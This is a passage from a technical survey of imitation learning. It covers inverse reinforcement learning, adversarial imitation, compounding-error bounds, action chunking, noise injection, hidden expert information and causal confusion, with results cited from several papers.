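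The trainer fits the weights by maximising the probability of the demonstrated paths. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is the model's average for that feature minus the drivers' average. If the model's routes contain more left turns than the drivers' routes, the trainer raises the cost of left turns. Listing every path is impossible, so the program computes the model's averages in two sweeps. The backward sweep adds up e^(−cost) over all ways of continuing from each state, which gives the probability of each action. The forward sweep uses those probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state. The problem is convex if the dynamics are deterministic. If actions have random results, the method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

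Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. They discarded short, circular and noisy trips, trained on a fifth of the rest, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
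| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities assigned to each action separately | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The third model in the table goes wrong when routes branch unevenly. If one of three equally good routes splits off at the first junction and the other two split from each other later, the model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because it compares whole routes.

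The learned weights are easy to interpret, since Ziebart and colleagues could convert them into seconds per turn and per mile of each type of road. But the gain over assuming the fastest route is modest. The test did not include a cloned policy, so it does not show that inferring the objective predicted routes better than copying would have.

### Adversarial imitation

Both methods depend on features that somebody has to choose. Ho and Ermon (2016) found in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that relying on such features can produce very poor policies. With four demonstrations, a feature-matching method equalled the expert at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but on a four-legged robot it did worse than choosing actions at random.

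"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" describes a policy by its *occupancy measure* ρ_π(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The paper proves that if the cost can be any function, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred costs discourage the learner from visiting some state–action pairs more often than the expert does. Since the resulting policy matches the expert's occupancy measure, an algorithm can aim for that match directly.

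An exact match is the wrong target when demonstrations are few, because the learner would have to avoid every pair that happens to be missing from them. Ho and Ermon therefore train a classifier D to estimate the probability that a pair came from the learner, and use it to measure how much the two sets of visits differ. The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_π*[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

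where H(π) is the entropy of the policy and λ sets how much randomness to encourage. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the classifier to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy by a small step of reinforcement learning, with log D(s, a) as the cost.

For a fixed policy, the best classifier gives each pair the value D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_π*). If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the expert does, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. If the expert visits it three times as often, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The learner minimises cost, so it moves towards pairs that it visits less often than the expert does.

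A similar classifier appeared earlier, in feature matching. Abbeel and Ng note that their search for weights is the same calculation a support vector machine, a standard classifier, performs to separate two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore interprets their "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far.

### Is a classifier an objective?

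The classifier stops being useful as a reward once training succeeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that when the learner matches the expert, the classifier must output 0.5 in all cases. The cost is then log 0.5, or −0.69, everywhere, and a constant cost makes every policy optimal. The driver in the toll example could not use such a classifier to decide whether to change routes during the roadworks. A classifier saved from earlier in training would not be constant, but it would reflect differences between the learner's behaviour at that point and the expert's, which may not be what the expert cared about.

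For this reason, researchers disagree about how to classify the method. Ho and Ermon themselves present it as a way to learn a policy directly, "bypassing any intermediate IRL step". Sun and van der Schaar list it under imitation learning and reserve inverse reinforcement learning for methods that produce a reward model, such as the related AIRL. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) says that adversarial and inverse methods share the same task. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method protects against drift, because it compares the learner's own runs with the expert's. But it may not produce an objective that can be reused, and reuse was the main reason for inferring one.

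### The 2016 comparison with cloning

Ho and Ermon's experiments did much to establish the view that cloning needs far more demonstrations than adversarial imitation. They used nine simulated control tasks and trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true rewards. The table gives results for four of the tasks, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
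|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −4% | 101% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 84% | 108% |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 | 39% | 76% |
| Ant | 25 | 77% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% |
| Humanoid | 240 | 59% | 108% |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 4 | 82% | −61% |
| Reacher | 18 | 98% | 89% |

Cloning did better on Reacher. Encouraging randomness raised the adversarial method's score there to 28% with four demonstrations and 98% with 18.

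The large differences on the walking tasks depend partly on how Ho and Ermon prepared the data. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state–action pairs, or roughly one step in 20 from a full run, which can last 1,000 steps. For cloning, they also set aside 30% of the pairs to decide when to stop training, so with four demonstrations it learned from about 140 pairs.

Thinning the demonstrations in this way hurts cloning more than the adversarial method, which collects extra information by running its own policy. It also means that Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning doesn't apply, because the guarantee assumes that the learner sees every step of each demonstration. A policy that agrees with the expert on 50 recorded steps may still disagree on the other 950. The experiment is good evidence that rollouts can make up for sparse recordings, but weaker evidence about how cloning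 would do with complete ones.

In *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues later compared several methods on simulated walking tasks. Cloning recovered the optimal policy with enough data, which they took as a sign that distribution shift was small. But on HalfCheetah, their own rollout-based method needed far less data than cloning.

### Three approaches in one game

Swamy and colleagues also provide a theory that covers all three approaches. They use *moment* to mean the average of some function of states and actions, such as one of Abbeel and Ng's features. They treat imitation as a game in which the learner chooses a policy π and an opponent chooses the function f whose moment differs most between learner and expert. If the learner can keep every such difference small, the imitation gap must also be small, provided that the opponent's functions include the one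 that matters for the true cost.

The approaches differ in what the opponent can compare. In the notation used here, the average differences per step are:

- Cloning: (1/T) · E_π*[Σ_t (f(s_t, π) − f(s_t, π*))]
- Interactive labels: (1/T) · E_π[Σ_t (f(s_t, π) − f(s_t, π*))]
- Matching on rollouts: (1/T) · (E_π[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)] − E_π*[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)])

The subscript of E shows who controls the run, and f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions π would choose in s. Suppose f is scaled to a fixed size and the learner limits the difference the opponent can achieve to at most ε.

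| Approach | What f represents | Growth of the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Total remaining cost after an action, with the learner in control | εT² |
| Interactive labels | Total remaining cost after an action, with the expert in control | εuT |
| Matching on rollouts | Cost of a single step | εT |

In cloning, f must account for all the later consequences of an action, because the opponent has no access to them. Those consequences can be as large as T, and multiplying by T steps gives T². With interactive labels, the expert's ability to recover limits the consequences to u, as in the bound for DAgger. With rollouts, the consequences appear in the data as states the expert did not visit, so f only has to account for one step at a time.

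Suppose a 100-step drive starts beside a cliff, and the learner drives off it at the first step with probability 0.1. If it falls, it receives a penalty of 1 at every step, so the expected total penalty is 10. On the expert's states, the learner errs only at the first step, so its average difference from the expert is 0.1/100, or 0.001. On its own rollouts, it spends 10% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, so the average difference is 0.1. Reducing that to 0.001 would require the learner to fall only once in a thousand drives, which would lower the expected total penalty to 0.1.

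The same ε is therefore much harder to achieve on rollouts. Swamy and colleagues warn that matching on rollouts does not solve the problem if the expert cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose the cliff runs along the whole road and the learner makes a fatal error with probability κ at each step. When κT is small, the learner spends a fraction of about κT/2 of the drive at the bottom. For a difference of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, κ has to be about 0.00002. The linear bound is correct, but on such a road ε is small only if the policy almost never makes a fatal error.

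### The price of rollouts

Matching on rollouts has a bound without u, but besides access to the environment it requires a much harder search for a policy.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the search with a task that branches like a tree, where every action leads to a new state. Three actions and 20 steps give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible runs. In the worst case, the learner has to search all of them, because the value of an early action depends on what follows. With cloning or interactive labelling, the learner only chooses among three actions at each step, or 60 options in total.

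Older inverse methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate objective. Adversarial imitation takes only a small step of reinforcement learning for each update of the classifier, but the total amount of reinforcement learning is still large. For the humanoid, Ho and Ermon's smallest dataset contained about 4,000 state–action pairs from the expert, while training used 75 million from the learner. A real car making five decisions a second would have to drive for almost six months without a break to collect that many. Ho and Ermon report that ordinary reinforcement learning needed a comparable amount to train the experts from the true reward.

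"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" suggests starting from a cloned policy to shorten the search. It also notes that interactive methods such as DAgger can manage with less experience because they can ask the expert which actions to take, whereas its own algorithm has to explore at random to find actions that bring its behaviour closer to the expert's.

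## Do copying errors grow when actions are continuous?

The quadratic bound for cloning depends on the learner matching actions exactly. This almost never happens when actions are real numbers, such as steering angles or joint torques, so the bound is uninformative for them. Foster and colleagues' log-loss guarantee has the same weakness.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that more data cannot fix this. Suppose the curvature of a road is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert's steering angle changes gradually with it. After N recordings at random curvatures, the learner has usually seen a curvature within about 1/N of any new one, so its angle is off by only about 1/N. But infinitely many gradual functions pass through the recorded points and differ between them. In the worst case, the probability that the learner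 chooses the exact angle at a new curvature is zero, however large N is. The Hellinger distance between learner and expert therefore stays at its maximum, and neither guarantee becomes informative.

Rounding angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible again, but it would leave an error of up to half a degree at every step, and these errors can also grow.

A guarantee for continuous actions therefore has to measure how far off the learner is. Suppose that changing one action by a distance δ, with the learner in control afterwards, changes the remaining cost by at most Lδ. Then

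J(π) − J(π*) ≤ L · Σ_t E_π*[‖π(s_t) − π*(s_t)‖].

The sum is the learner's total copying error on the expert's states, and supervised learning can make it small. If L stays fixed as T grows, cloning is safe. If any deviation of the learner's car shrinks by 10% per step, the effects of one error add up to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times its original size. If a deviation instead grows by 5% per step, it is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

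### Exponential growth in a stable system

Engineers call a system *stable* if disturbances die out. A marble in a bowl is stable, and a pencil balanced on its tip is not. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strict version of this idea. Take two runs that start in different states, s_1 and s′_1, and receive different actions. The system is stable if the distance between the runs always satisfies

‖s_{t+1} − s′_{t+1}‖ ≤ M · r^t · ‖s_1 − s′_1‖ + M · Σ_k r^(t−k) · ‖a_k − a′_k‖

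for some fixed M and some r below 1. Every past difference, in the starting state or in an action, then fades exponentially. The system is *open-loop* stable if this holds when the actions follow a fixed script, and *closed-loop* stable if it holds when a policy responds to the state and a and a′ are disturbances added to its actions.

Their main theorem assumes both kinds of stability. Left alone, the system settles down, and the expert also recovers from any push. The expert is deterministic and smooth, and the recordings contain no noise. Even so, there are problems of this kind in which a learner can achieve a small copying error ε on the expert's states, yet its expected extra cost is at least of order

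1.05^T · ε,

until it reaches a threshold that depends on how smooth the policy is. The number 1.05 belongs to their particular construction, but it gives an idea of how little extra data helps. Halving ε makes up for only 14 additional steps. If ε falls in proportion to 1/N, that means twice as many demonstrations for every 14 steps.

The theorem covers every learner that trains only on the recordings and outputs what the paper calls a simple policy. A simple policy chooses its action from the current state alone, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Ordinary regression networks fit this description, as do policies that add a fixed amount of Gaussian noise. The theorem applies regardless of the training method, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning without rollouts and even a method that is given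 the true cost function.

### Two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart

The proof uses a pair of systems that look identical in the recordings but require opposite corrections. The table gives one such pair from the proof. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, a and b.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + a | −0.9x + 0.6y + a |
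| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + b | 0.2y + b |
| Expert's a | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's b | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems are stable when a and b are zero. In each one, the expert brings x to 0 in one step and shrinks y to a fifth of its size. If x is 0 in all the recordings, both experts choose a = −0.6y and b = 0, and both systems respond in the same way, so the recordings do not show which system the learner is in.

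To copy the expert, the learner must use a = kx − 0.6y for some k that the recordings do not determine. System 1 multiplies x by 1.4 + k at each step, which shrinks x only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4. System 2 multiplies x by k − 0.9, which shrinks it only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges do not overlap, and even with the best compromise, k = −0.25, x grows by 15% per step in both systems. A deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

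Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it would copy the expert poorly whenever y is not 0. System 1 is stable by itself only because y pulls x back, and the expert's term −0.6y cancels that pull. A learner that copies this term without the matching correction for x removes the pull that kept the system stable.

The full construction also needs a source for the first small deviation in x. In a separate region of the state space, the right action depends on a curved function that the learner can only estimate. The expert's action there takes the system exactly to zero, but the learner's action takes it slightly to one side.

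The ambiguity matters because the dynamics are unknown. If they were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that keep the real system stable. This would avoid the exponential growth, though the search might take a lot of computation.

### Policies that escape the bound

The proof requires each restriction on simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several strategies that violate one of these restrictions, and all are easy to follow in the example above.

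A policy with a clock can alternate between k = −1.4 and k = 0.9. One of these values is right for the system and sets x to exactly 0. The other multiplies the deviation by 2.3, but the policy uses it at most once before x reaches 0. A policy with a memory can compare the last two states to identify the system, then use the right k from then on. A policy with neither a clock nor a memory can choose between the two values at random at each step. After ten steps, the chance that x has never been set to 0 is about one in a thousand, but in that case the deviation has grown roughly 4,000-fold.

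These strategies resemble methods already used in robotics. A policy that executes a chunk of several actions from one observation does not choose each action from the current state. A diffusion policy can randomise differently in different states. Diffusion policies are usually used because experts sometimes have several valid actions, but the argument here would apply even to an expert who always takes the same action in a given state.

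However, randomness helps less than it appears to. A second theorem covers a much broader class of random policies with smooth averages, including most mixtures. Their error still grows exponentially until it reaches about ε^p, for some p below 1. With p = 0.8, a copying error of 0.0001 could grow to about 0.0006. The damage is far smaller, but the error in use then falls more slowly than the copying error as data accumulate. Recordings with x = 0 throughout also do not train a diffusion network to produce the two useful responses to a sideways deviation.

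In simulations of the hard system, an ordinary regression policy's deviation grew during use even though its validation loss fell during training. A diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Random actions beat every learned policy, because the system settles down unless it is steered in the wrong direction. These results confirm that the construction works as intended, but the system was built to defeat cloning, so they do not show how common such systems are.

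Recordings that cover more states can also limit how fast errors grow. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region at each step after the first, and the expert recovers from disturbances, the gap for plain cloning grows only in proportion to T times the copying error, plus a term for the edges of the region. In the example, recordings with a range of values of x would reveal k. The required spread is hard to get, because a skilled expert's runs tend to stay close together.

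### When the system itself is unstable

None of these policies is enough in general if the system is not open-loop stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some such problems, every method that learns only from the expert's recordings has an expected extra cost of at least order 2^T · ε, up to a constant limit. This holds even if the policy has a memory, randomises its actions in any way and changes abruptly from one state to the next.

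The theorem again describes a worst case, and it requires many state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps. With a single unstable variable, the alternating strategy would still work. The theorem rules out a general remedy that leaves the recordings unchanged. An expert who can label the learner's own states provides other data, but there may be easier ways to get such data.

### Executing several actions at once

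In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two such designs, one for each kind of system. For open-loop stable systems, they study *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the current state, predicts the next ℓ actions and carries them all out before observing the state again.

While a chunk is running, its actions do not respond to deviations, so they cannot amplify them, and the system's own stability reduces them. A deviation can grow when the policy observes the state again and plans the next chunk. Suppose a new plan can multiply a deviation by up to five, and the system removes 10% of the remaining deviation per step. A chunk of 16 steps then shrinks the deviation overall, since 5 × 0.9^16 is about 0.93. If a new plan could multiply the deviation by ten, the chunk would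 need 22 steps. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification.

If the chunks are long enough, the total squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's is at most a constant times the squared copying error, and the constant does not depend on T. The theorem assumes that each chunk is what a stable policy would do in some imagined system where that policy works. Ordinary training does not enforce this assumption, even though the imagined system need not resemble the real one.

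The theory also predicts that the learner must *execute* the chunk to benefit, because predicting 16 actions and using only the first does not change the feedback loop. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated robot task. They used a deterministic expert network and full information about the state, so neither hidden information nor variety in the demonstrations could explain the result. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted had a smaller effect.

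In that task, the policy commands positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them. This controller makes the system that the policy commands stable. HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly there. Chunking therefore suits a particular kind of robot interface, and even there the robot cannot react to unexpected events until the chunk ends.

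### Noise during the demonstration

For systems that may be unstable, the recordings have to change. One way is to disturb the expert deliberately, which Laskey and colleagues proposed in 2017 under the name DART. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, DART adapts the noise to the learned policy and collects data in several rounds. They analyse a simpler version with a single round:

1. Record some of the demonstrations normally.
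2. In the others, let the expert choose an action at each step, but add random noise before the robot carries it out.
3. Record the action the expert chose, without the noise.
4. Train on both sets together by ordinary cloning.

The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next action shows how to correct that. In the two-system example, a single push that moves x away from 0 shows whether the expert responds with −1.4x or 0.9x. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose, but the correct steering direction had to come from a formula instead of the expert.

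If the system and the policies are smooth and the expert recovers from disturbances, the squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's is at most of order

(T/σ²) · (squared copying error on the mixed recordings),

where σ is the size of the noise. The exponential growth is gone even if the system is unstable without the expert. The noise does not have to push the robot in every possible direction, either. A learner's errors enter the system through its actions, and so does the noise, so the directions in which errors would grow fastest are also the ones the noise explores most.

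In a nonlinear system, added noise shifts the average path away from the expert's usual path. A learner trained only on noisy runs can therefore be left with an error of order σ⁴ that more data will not remove, so the noise would have to be very small. Including runs recorded without added noise avoids this error and allows larger noise in the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on simulated walking and running robots, with trained networks as experts. On HalfCheetah, large enough noise worked about as well as DAgger and DART and required no rollouts of the learner. Recording the noisy actions as labels ruined the policy. On the humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise. Early learned policies performed badly there, so their rollouts supplied poor training states, and DART could make its noise too strong.

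These results show that recovery data can replace interaction with the learner in some tasks. They are less informative about human experts, because an expert network can respond well to a robot that jerks at every step, but a person may find it hard to demonstrate anything delicate that way. The paper cautions against uniform noise for highly dexterous robots. The guarantee also covers only the neighbourhood that the noise explores, so it requires a learner that is already accurate enough to stay there. Interaction can find the larger mistakes that a poor policy makes.

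### Acting on an older observation

Experiments from 2026 cast doubt on whether chunking helps robots mainly for the reason the theory gives. Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. They trained networks to predict 20 actions at a time, then used the predictions in different ways. The table shows success rates for the best chunk length or delay. In the last column, the policy picks a delay at random at each step.

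| Task | Newest observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay did better than action chunks on the 90 Libero tasks, which are simulated household manipulations with 50 human demonstrations each. The delayed policy takes in a new observation at every step, so carrying out several actions without a new observation cannot have been essential on these tasks.

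Chunking helps partly because people respond to more than what is in front of them. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. When opening a drawer, for example, they paused at the handle before pulling. A policy that uses only the current observation cannot determine how long the pause has lasted, but one that uses the observation of the approach to the handle can predict both the pause and its end. This does not fully explain the benefit, because the tasks in which the demonstrators' actions depended most on the past were not clearly the ones in which chunking helped most.

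Lazzati and colleagues argue that old observations also limit compounding, because the robot had accumulated less error when it made them. For deterministic systems that do not magnify differences in a single step, they prove that a policy using only the newest state can have a gap of order 2^T · ε. With either a chunk or a delay of k steps, the gap is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k) · ε. For T = 100 and k = 10, this reduces the multiplier of ε from about 10^30 to about 26 billion. That is still too large to be a useful guarantee, so the theorem is better evidence that chunks and delays have similar effects than that either one controls the error in practice.

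A fixed delay performed worse than chunking on the Robomimic tasks and on three tasks with a real robot arm. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to *implicit ensembling*. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict the same action from many past observations, so it resembles a collection of separate predictors. A random delay uses all of them, and it came close to chunking in simulation and matched or exceeded it on the real arm. An ensemble of separately trained networks did better still, reaching 41.5% on Transport.

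The ensemble explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ensembles usually help because averaging cancels individual errors, but averaging the predictions from different delays gave only 42.2% on Tool Hang, less than the best fixed delay. Choosing one of the predictions at random worked much better, and the experiments do not establish why. The equivalence also broke down at 50 to 60 decisions per second, above the usual 15 to 20, where delayed policies could not match chunking. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update their movements more slowly than that, so neighbouring actions belong to the same movement.

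### Experts who remember

A second set of experiments varied the expert instead. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies that predicted 15 actions from the two most recent frames. They then varied how many of those actions the robot executed before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number worked best in all four simulated tasks. With an artificial expert that used only information available to the learner, executing one action at a time was best or close to it.

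They could also bring back the original pattern, in which executing several actions at once helped, by giving the artificial expert some human habits. In a task where the robot screws a leg into a table top, for example, the expert waited a hidden number of steps or repeated an alignment movement a hidden number of times. Policies that took new observations too often tended to get stuck, lining up the leg over and over without inserting it, because two frames do not show how many attempts have already been made.

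To test the rival explanation, Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce compounding errors in the same task. With 100 demonstrations from the artificial expert that did not rely on the past, the best policy executed four actions at a time, as the theory of compounding would suggest. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 made little difference to the best number of actions. Three rounds of 40 expert corrections lowered it slightly for this expert, but not noticeably for the one with human habits. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless aligning, because they contained the same hidden pauses and repetitions.

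This helps reconcile the conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from chunking on Tool Hang with at most 100 demonstrations, and Libero has only 50 per task, so compounding errors may have mattered more in those experiments. Zeng and colleagues suggest another possible cause for the Tool Hang result. The expert in that task succeeded only about 70% of the time, and removing its failures from the data could have made the remaining behaviour depend on the past.

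Their comparison of causes is limited to a single task, in which the robot's low-level controller already provides stability. It also measures how many actions a policy should execute, and compounding errors could lower success at every setting without changing which one is best. The experiment shows why robots trained on plentiful data still benefit from chunks, but it does not measure how errors grow with T or contradict the theorem about unstable systems.

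If the learner lacks the expert's memory, an alternative to chunking is to give it more past frames. With 16 to 20 frames instead of two, policies for the table-leg task did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. After 1,000 demonstrations from the artificial expert with human habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time and the best two-frame policy 90.6%. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best success rate rose from 75% to 90% with eight frames, but with only 20 trials per setting this difference could be due to chance.

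A policy that uses a longer history needs more data because it has many more possible inputs. Lazzati and colleagues found that policies with a full history usually performed much worse than delayed policies when demonstrations were scarce. Chunks may still be better for small datasets.

### The controller underneath

How far a copying error moves the robot also depends on a component that imitation learning usually takes as given. Many policies output a target position, which a low-level controller turns into a motor torque:

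torque = K_p · (target − position) − K_d · velocity + gravity compensation.

K_p sets the stiffness, or how hard the joint pulls towards the target, and K_d sets the damping, which resists movement. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculates how these settings, called gains, affect a policy whose targets contain random errors. For a single joint, the variance of the resulting position error settles at

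σ²K_p / (2K_d),

where σ² measures the strength of the errors in the targets. Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it.

Seo then bounds the probability that the robot strays too far from the expert's path. The bound depends on the sum of the validation loss and an allowance for generalisation, multiplied by the controller's amplification. Ignoring the allowance, a controller with twice the loss but a quarter of the amplification has a better bound. This fits experiments by Bronars and colleagues. According to Seo, they found that soft, heavily damped controllers led to more successful policies despite higher validation losses. Choosing the controller's gains by validation loss alone could therefore select the wrong ones.

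The calculation assumes that errors in the targets are independent from one step to the next and average zero. A drifting policy's errors meet neither condition, because each depends on where the earlier ones have taken the robot. Seo proposes a larger error allowance when errors are correlated, but the model still treats them as an external disturbance. The model can be used to calculate how strongly a controller passes on a given amount of error, but not whether the policy will respond to the resulting deviation by deviating further.

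## What happens when the expert knows more than the learner can see?

More demonstrations usually improve a cloned policy if the learner can represent the expert's policy, but not when the expert acts on information the learner never receives. A human driver may hear a siren that a camera cannot record, and a planning program in a simulator may use the positions of objects hidden behind a wall. Two situations can then look identical to the learner but call for different actions, so no policy available to the learner can reproduce the expert's behaviour.

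Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two identical doors, and only the expert can see which. The expert always opens the door with the prize. In the recordings, the learner sees the same image every time, followed by "left" half the time and "right" the other half. A thousand more recordings would only help the learner estimate these proportions more precisely.

The policy with the lowest log loss opens each door with probability 0.5, so it finds the prize half the time. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule: the best imitation of a better-informed expert is the expert's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the learner. (They use "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the two policies, not for the difference in cost.)

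Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, show that the remaining loss equals the *conditional mutual information* between the expert's action and the hidden information. This measures how much the hidden information reveals about the action beyond what the learner can already see. In the two-door example, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, and no change to the learner can reduce it.

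### The brake light

Extra information can also make a cloned policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two cloned drivers. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked.

If the expert brakes for 20 frames at a time, the light is already on in 19 of them, so the rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the recordings very well. It fails only in the frame where braking begins, the frame that matters for a pedestrian in the road. When the first clone drives on its own, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it brakes. The second clone has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

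*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. De Haan and colleagues produced it in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the learner's input. Clones with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as clones without it, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out recordings but played worse.

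Wang and colleagues tested driving policies in the game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the held-out recordings better than one without them, but it drove about half as far (145 versus 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 versus 1.30).

One remedy is to train a single network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that works. The trainer can run the network with different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions. On two control tasks, tens of runs were enough. DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels on one of them and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. The search works best if each input represents a separate feature of the scene, which raw pixels do not. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games.

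Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. If the learner can see both the pedestrian and the light, nothing is hidden, and enough varied recordings would show that drivers brake for pedestrians while the light is off. They attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable policy class, and say it gets worse because the learner's mistakes affect its later inputs. Cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with stronger optimisation and different networks.

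The causal explanation is right if the learner cannot see the hazard. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden variable that affects both the braking and the light. Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning would fail in this case, even with unlimited data.

### Why a policy repeats its own actions

The natural way to supply missing information, such as speed, is to give the learner a history of observations and actions. But the history also includes the previous action, which in the expert's demonstrations is often the best predictor of the next one. A clone may therefore learn to repeat its own last action, for example by keeping a stopped car stopped. Researchers call this *copycat* or *latching* behaviour.

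In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues isolate the effect in a game with five levers. One lever is correct for the whole run, and only the expert knows which. Each pull produces a "right" or "wrong" signal that is sometimes false. The learner sees every past pull and signal, so it could identify the correct lever by trying them all. But under many settings, a cloned policy picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it, so it succeeds in one run out of five, even after 2,000 pulls.

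Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 99% of the time, and the signal is false 30% of the time. The learner first pulls lever 3 by chance, and the signal is "wrong".

- If an expert had pulled lever 3, that would be strong evidence in its favour. The expert pulls it with probability 0.99 if it is correct, and with probability 0.0025 if some other lever is. The ratio is 396.
- The signal is weak evidence against lever 3. "Wrong" has probability 0.3 if the lever is correct and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of 0.43.

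Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 170 to 1 for lever 3 over each of the other four, or a 98% chance that it is correct. The signal alone would give 10%. The calculation is valid for the expert's runs, where the pull reflects the expert's knowledge, but in the learner's own run the pull was a guess, so each repetition adds more false evidence.

Expert labels on the learner's rollouts remove this correlation. After the learner pulls lever 3 by chance, the expert's label is the correct lever, whether or not that is lever 3. Over many such runs, the label doesn't depend on the learner's guess, so only the signal helps to predict it. Similarly, when the learner brakes a car for no reason, the expert gives the label "accelerate", so braking no longer predicts more braking.

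Swamy and colleagues prove a matching result for long runs. With interactive labels, the average performance gap per step between learner and expert is eventually at most uε, where ε is the error that remains late in the run and u is the recoverability constant. The bound for cloning instead adds up all the errors since the start, and in some problems early mistakes do reduce the learner's performance throughout the run. The result requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden information. It also ignores the first few mistakes, so it gives no useful guarantee for a learner that can open only one door.

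They tested this with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Adding the last five time steps to the input lowered the reward of the cloned policies but caused no sharp decline with DAgger. But history slightly helped cloning in the table-leg task of Zeng and colleagues, where the extra frames could reveal the expert's hidden pauses and repetitions.

Some remedies need only recordings, with no interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), for example, relies on knowing that the previous action is the misleading input. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such methods can have strong guarantees. The problem persists in current robot models, and in some of them the actions depend on the camera's viewpoint and not on the instruction. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026),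 each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or burdensome expert queries, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

### When cloning is enough

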